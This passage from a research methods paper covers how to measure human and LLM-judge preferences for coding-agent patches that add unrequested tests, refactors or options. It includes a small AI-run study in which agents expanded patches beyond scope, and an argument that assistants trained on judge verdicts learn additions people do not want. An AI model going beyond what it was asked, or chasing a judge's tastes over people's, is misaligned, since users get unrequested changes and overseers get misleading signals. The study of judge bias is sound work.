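Three Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewers then scored each result from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind of request the agent had received. In 30 matched comparisons, the average patch was 45% larger under the contract, mostly because of extra tests. The score for keeping to scope fell from 5.00 to 4.87. It was lower under the contract in four comparisons and higher in none, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. In their notes, the reviewers sometimes treated the more thorough tests as mild over-delivery.

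The same reviewers nevertheless accepted more of the contract results without reservations (93% of reviews, compared with 86%), although this difference could also be due to chance. Judges may therefore notice that an output goes beyond the request and still approve of it, so a scope score can't measure overall preference. The acceptance rates can't show that the reviewers liked the extra tests, because the contracts also made the agents' reports twice as long and much better documented, with evidence scores rising from 3.90 to 4.73.

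The scope scale couldn't distinguish a patch with no extras from one with a few harmless ones, because the three reviewers' median score was the maximum for every result in the ordinary condition. Side-by-side comparison avoids this problem. The agents, the reviewers and the AI assistant that ran the study and drafted the paper all belonged to the same model family, and no human reviewed any of the results.

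### Comparing judges with people pair by pair

People and a judge can have the same preference rate and still want different additions, much as people and reward models liked different flattering answers. These invented preference rates show how it could happen with code:

| Addition | People choose expanded | Judge chooses expanded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive check | 78% | 58% | −20 points |
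| New option | 52% | 78% | +26 points |
| Refactor | 50% | 68% | +18 points |
| Documentation | 76% | 52% | −24 points |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 0 |

A coding assistant trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to add options and refactors that people hardly care about, and too few of the checks and explanations they like. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the judge could replace the raters.

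For each pair $i$, the analysis compares $h_i$, the share of people who chose the expanded version, with $j_i$, the share of the judge's runs that chose it, averaged over both orders. A large gap on one pair is weak evidence of a real difference because, with ten raters per pair, chance alone moves $h_i$ by about 15 points in either direction. Gaps that recur across many pairs with the same kind of addition are much stronger evidence.

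The correlation between $h_i$ and $j_i$ measures how closely the judge ranks the pairs as people do, but rater noise lowers it even for a perfect judge. To estimate the effect of this noise, researchers can randomly split each pair's raters into two halves and correlate the halves. If that correlation is 0.5, a judge whose scores equaled people's true preference rates would have a correlation of about 0.71 ($\sqrt{0.5}$) with either half, because only the raters' scores would contain rater noise. A judge that reaches 0.5 matches one half of the raters as well as the other half does, but is still well below the possible 0.71.

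Agreement with individual raters is easier to explain but easier to misread. If 64% of raters choose the expanded version in every pair, two raters will agree 54% of the time, as calculated earlier. A judge that always chose the expanded version without reading anything would agree with a rater 64% of the time. So a judge can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other and still have poor judgment. A useful judge has to do better than a rule that always picks the more popular version.

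The comparison is worth repeating for each group of raters and each instruction, because a judge might agree closely with novices and hardly at all with maintainers. The scope instruction could also lower a judge's rate from 80% to the human 64% by making it reject the defensive checks that people wanted but still choose the refactors. The judge's average would then match the human rate, even though its choices correlated less with people's than before.

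## Analysing the choices and sizing the study

The main result is the average preference rate for expanded over minimal versions across all tasks. Researchers should name it as the main result before they collect any choices, because the study will also produce rates for each control version, kind of addition, group of raters and judge, and one of these will probably look striking by luck. Every pair should go to the same number of raters, so that no task gets extra weight because more people judged it.

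### A rule for ties

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of votes between anonymous models, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, but they were 1.37 times as likely on requests that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy. A tie therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rater compared two patches and found them equally valuable. If both patches fix a one-line bug, the rater may not care what else they change.

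A workable rule has three parts:

1. The preference rate pools the decided comparisons from all pairs, with the share of ties next to it.
2. For statistical tests, each pair gets a *score*, which is the share of raters who chose the expanded version plus half the share who tied. A score of 50% means no lean either way.
3. "I can't judge" counts towards neither number, but the study reports how many raters chose it.

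The score keeps a pair with few decided votes from distorting the average. If nine of ten raters call a tie and the tenth picks the expanded version, the pair's preference rate is 100% but its score is 55%.

Baumgardner and Tatham, two market researchers, object to splitting ties evenly because it adds answers that nobody gave and makes the usual formula for the noise inaccurate. Calculating the noise from the variation between pairs avoids the second problem. They consider it especially dangerous to divide ties in proportion to the decided votes. Suppose 48 raters choose the expanded version, 32 choose the minimal one and 20 tie. The 48–32 split is not significant at the 5% level, but dividing the ties in proportion turns it into a significant 60–40 split.

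Leaving out ties can also distort the link between the preference rate and reward scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties. In Davidson's model, the log-odds among decided votes still equal the score difference, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out. In Rao and Kupper's model, a rater declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, so weak preferences drop out. If 31% of raters tied under this model, a score difference of 0.575 would give 68% among decided votes instead of the usual 64%. Neither model is a safe basis for correcting the rate, because both assume that ties are more common between closely matched options, a pattern Tang and colleagues hardly observed.

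Including a few pairs of identical patches helps with interpreting ties. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) notes that many people report a preference even between identical samples. If half of the raters do so with identical patches, but 90% do so with real pairs and split evenly, many of them probably have real preferences in opposite directions. The identical pairs need a lot of votes, though, because one published test of this kind gives too many false alarms when the baseline comes from a small sample.

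### A model of the choices

A single regression can use the comparisons with the control versions as well as the main ones. It gives each version three codes:

| Version | Addition | Length | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer control | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Polished control | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expanded | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let $A$, $L$ and $P$ be the left version's codes minus the right version's. The log-odds that rater $i$ chooses the left version in task $t$, where the addition is $k$, are

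$$b_i + (\beta_A + u_t + v_i + w_k)\,A + \beta_L L + \beta_P P.$$

- $\beta_A$ is the average effect of an addition compared with a control of the same length. It includes any polish that the addition brings with it, such as a clear error message.
- $\beta_L$ and $\beta_P$ are the effects of length and polish without new functions.
- $b_i$ is rater $i$'s tendency to pick whichever version is on the left. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) likewise gives each listener a separate position bias.
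- $u_t$ allows additions to be more welcome in some tasks than in others, for example in a weekend project rather than a payment system.
- $v_i$ allows some raters to like additions more than others do.
- $w_k$ allows raters to like one addition, such as the window check, more than another for the same task, such as `decimals`.

The last three terms and the variation in $b_i$ are *random effects*, which means the model treats the tasks, raters and additions in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. It can separate $u_t$ from $w_k$ only if some tasks appear with more than one addition. If the study includes the expanded version with the short report, the model needs another term for the report.

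The sum $\beta_A + \beta_L$ is the total effect of the expanded version relative to the minimal one for a typical rater, task and addition. The average preference rate across all raters, tasks and additions is closer to 50% than the typical rate. For example, if the sum is 0.575 and the random effects have a combined standard deviation of 1.5, the typical rate is 64% but the average is about 61%. The main result is the average rate, so the researchers need to average the model's predicted probabilities.

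If the study compares only expanded and minimal versions, a simpler statistical model is enough. *PLURAL* (2026), a study of cultural values, modelled whether evaluators chose its system over a baseline, with random effects for participant, question and country. Overall, evaluators chose its system over one baseline 66% of the time.

Small studies can't support every random effect. Hou and colleagues included many random effects in their model of SciArena's thousands of votes, but only one, for the field of the question, in their model of 169 human votes from ResearchQA. The choice of random effects can change the conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with its own first model, which was misspecified. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which terms to drop if the model can't be fitted.

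Comparing groups of raters also requires checking whether their coefficients differ only by a common factor. If maintainers' coefficients for additions, length and polish are all 1.5 times those of novices, the two groups may have the same tastes, with maintainers choosing more consistently. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge* used a test of this kind to compare listeners' answers to two questions.

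### How many judgments the study needs

The number of judgments depends on the smallest preference the study should be able to detect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance (the *power*) of a significant result at the 5% level if the true rate is 60%. The number of independent judgments is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194.$$

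Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. An example in a standard from ASTM uses 90% power for the same 60:40 split, which would take 259 judgments.

Judgments of the same pair aren't independent, because raters all respond to the same addition. The *design effect* corrects for this. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of judgments per pair and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five raters and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The study then needs 194 × 2.2, or about 427 judgments, rounded up to 430 so that each of 86 pairs gets five.

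| Judgments per pair | Design effect | Pairs | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 86 | 430 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 65 | 1,300 |

The study would need at least 59 pairs even with an unlimited number of raters. If 30% of raters call a tie, each pair needs about seven raters to produce five decided judgments.

Each rater will usually judge several pairs, which adds a second kind of clustering. If everyone judges ten pairs and a rater's choices on different pairs have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect rises by 9 × 0.1, to 3.1, and the study needs 605 judgments on 121 pairs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar increase. In its toxicity data, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for how raters behaved across items.

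Ignoring clustering can make results look much more precise than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports a standard error of 0.44 on the DROP test when every question is treated as independent, and 1.34 after correcting for the fact that several questions share a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors of typical language model evaluations were 40–60% too small.

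Researchers can only guess the correlations until they measure them in a pilot study. They can then simulate choices from the model many times, with the planned numbers of tasks and raters, and count how often the analysis detects the preference. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most power formulas don't cover designs in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. Their rule of thumb, 1,600 observations per condition, is for reaction times and doesn't apply to choices.

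Detecting a difference between groups of raters takes far more data than detecting an overall preference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) explains that a difference between two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If novices choose the expanded version 65% of the time and maintainers 55%, the difference is as large as the overall lean of 10 points, so detecting it takes about four times as many judgments, or 1,720 instead of 430. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many judgments as detecting the overall lean. A study sized only for the overall effect would detect that smaller difference 10% of the time, and the statistically significant estimates would on average be more than three times the true difference.

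*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* notes that the shape of the difference also affects the sample size needed. If novices choose the expanded version 60% of the time and maintainers choose it 40% of the time, about 190 independent judgments are enough to detect the 20-point difference. Somewhat fewer are needed if both groups judge the same pairs, because differences between the pairs partly cancel out.

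Running a model judge several times on each pair reduces only the noise within that pair. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, running each question twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of zero, a judge that picks the expanded version in 60% of runs might pick it every time, which hides how close the decision was.

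### When the rate is close to 50%

A non-significant result may mean that raters are nearly indifferent or that the study was too small to detect a preference. With 200 independent judgments and a rate of 52%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 59%, so a sizeable preference in either direction is still possible. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles with the words "no effect" in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

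To support a claim of indifference, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, such as 5 points, within which a preference would be too small to matter. They then run two tests, one of whether the rate is above 45% and one of whether it is below 55%. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval between 45% and 55%. The scores are the right measure here because ties are evidence of indifference.

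If the true rate is exactly 50%, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 857$$

independent judgments. With five raters per pair and a design effect of 2.2, that becomes 1,890 judgments on 378 pairs.

Suppose such a study has no ties and raters choose the expanded version 971 times, or 51.4%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 2.2 / 1890} \approx 0.017.$$

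The rate is 3.7 standard errors above 45% and 2.1 below 55%. Both distances exceed the required 1.645, so the study can reject an average preference of 5 points or more in either direction. The 90% interval is 48.6% to 54.2%. With the same rate but only 430 judgments, the interval would be 45.5% to 57.3%, and the result would be inconclusive.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends stating the margin prominently and justifying it. A margin of 5 points may be too wide for this experiment, because training can amplify a slight preference. But a margin of 2 points would need over 5,000 independent judgments.

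### Many different additions

An equivalence test can also pass when raters care a great deal, if their liking for added tests cancels out their dislike of refactors.

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a study in which students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in open or closed poses. On average, the pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original paper concluded that poses had no influence. But students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an open one, and about half of the individual effects were significant. Simonsohn recommends plotting the result for every item and checking whether the results vary more than they would by chance.

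The number of different additions also limits what the study can claim. If every expanded version adds a rounding option, even a thousand raters can show only what people think of rounding options. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that using too few items can make it unclear what a study measured and how far the result applies elsewhere. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new items as well as new people.

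Researchers disagree about how many items are enough. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting small effects may take more than 100 items, and discusses ways to limit the burden on participants. Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen items can be enough, because what matters is whether the effect has the cause researchers think it has. His argument suits testing whether raters respond to an addition itself rather than its length, since a few carefully matched controls can answer that. It doesn't help with estimating how often raters prefer the additions that AI systems write, because those additions vary so much.

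Even 86 pairs give only a rough estimate of raters' preference for each kind of addition. If 20 of the pairs include an added refactor and five raters judge each pair, the margin of error for refactors is about 15 percentage points.

### A small study from counts to conclusion

In this invented study, 120 raters each judged one of twelve pairs, ten raters to a pair. Half of the raters for each pair saw the expanded version on the left. The expanded version added an unrequested test in eight pairs and a refactor in the other four.

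| Pair | Addition | Chose expanded | Chose minimal | Tied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test | 5 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| 2 | test | 4 | 0 | 6 | 70% |
| 3 | test | 5 | 1 | 4 | 70% |
| 4 | test | 4 | 0 | 6 | 70% |
| 5 | test | 7 | 0 | 3 | 85% |
| 6 | test | 3 | 0 | 7 | 65% |
| 7 | test | 5 | 0 | 5 | 75% |
| 8 | test | 6 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 9 | refactor | 2 | 7 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | refactor | 3 | 6 | 1 | 35% |
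| 11 | refactor | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| 12 | refactor | 1 | 8 | 1 | 15% |
| Total | | 49 | 29 | 42 | 58% |

The preference rate is 49 out of 78, or 63%, with 35% ties. The test uses the twelve scores, which have an average of 58.3% and a standard deviation of 23.1 points, so the standard error is 23.1/√12, or 6.7 points. The average is 1.25 standard errors above 50%. If there were no preference, a gap at least this large would occur about 24% of the time (the *p-value* is 0.24). This isn't enough evidence to establish a preference, and the 90% interval, from 46% to 70%, is too wide to establish indifference.

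The results are much clearer when the two kinds of addition are separated. Pairs with tests average 73% (95% interval 68% to 78%), and pairs with refactors average 29% (11% to 46%). These raters liked added tests and disliked refactors, although four refactors are little evidence for any general claim. The overall average also depends on the mix of additions, falling from 58% to 51% if the two kinds are given equal weight. A study meant to predict the effect of real additions should therefore weight each kind by how often AI systems produce it.

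Three mistakes would turn the inconclusive overall result into a significant preference for additions.

- *Dropping ties within each pair.* Pair 6 then counts as 100% on the strength of three votes. The average of the twelve rates rises to 73%, with a p-value of 0.046.
- *Ignoring clustering.* Treating the 78 decided votes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02. The calculation ignores how much the result depends on which twelve additions the researchers happened to use.
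- *Excluding pairs after seeing the choices.* Someone could decide that the refactors in pairs 9 and 12 were unusually clumsy. Without them, the average score is 66% and the p-value is 0.01. The reason might even be true, but nobody would have looked for it if raters had liked those refactors.

### What to publish

A reader should be able to repeat the analysis and try a different tie rule or set of exclusions. That requires:

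- the analysis plan with its date, including the main result, the tie rule, the equivalence margin and the reasons for choosing it
- the scope rule, the labels for every addition and the labellers' agreement on each kind
- every request, patch and report, with the results of the correctness checks
- all discarded pairs, with the reason for each and whether the decision came before or after the choices
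- the exact question and a picture of the screen
- how the study recruited raters, what it paid them, and their results on the skill tasks
- each individual choice, with an anonymous rater number, the order of the versions, and any tie or "can't judge" answer
- the numbers of tasks, additions, raters and judgments, next to standard errors that allow for clustering
- the regression formula, the estimated variation between tasks, raters and additions, and the code
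- the preference rate and share of ties for each kind of addition and each control, and a plot of every pair
- the version, settings and full prompt of each model judge, with its results in both orders and its unusable answers
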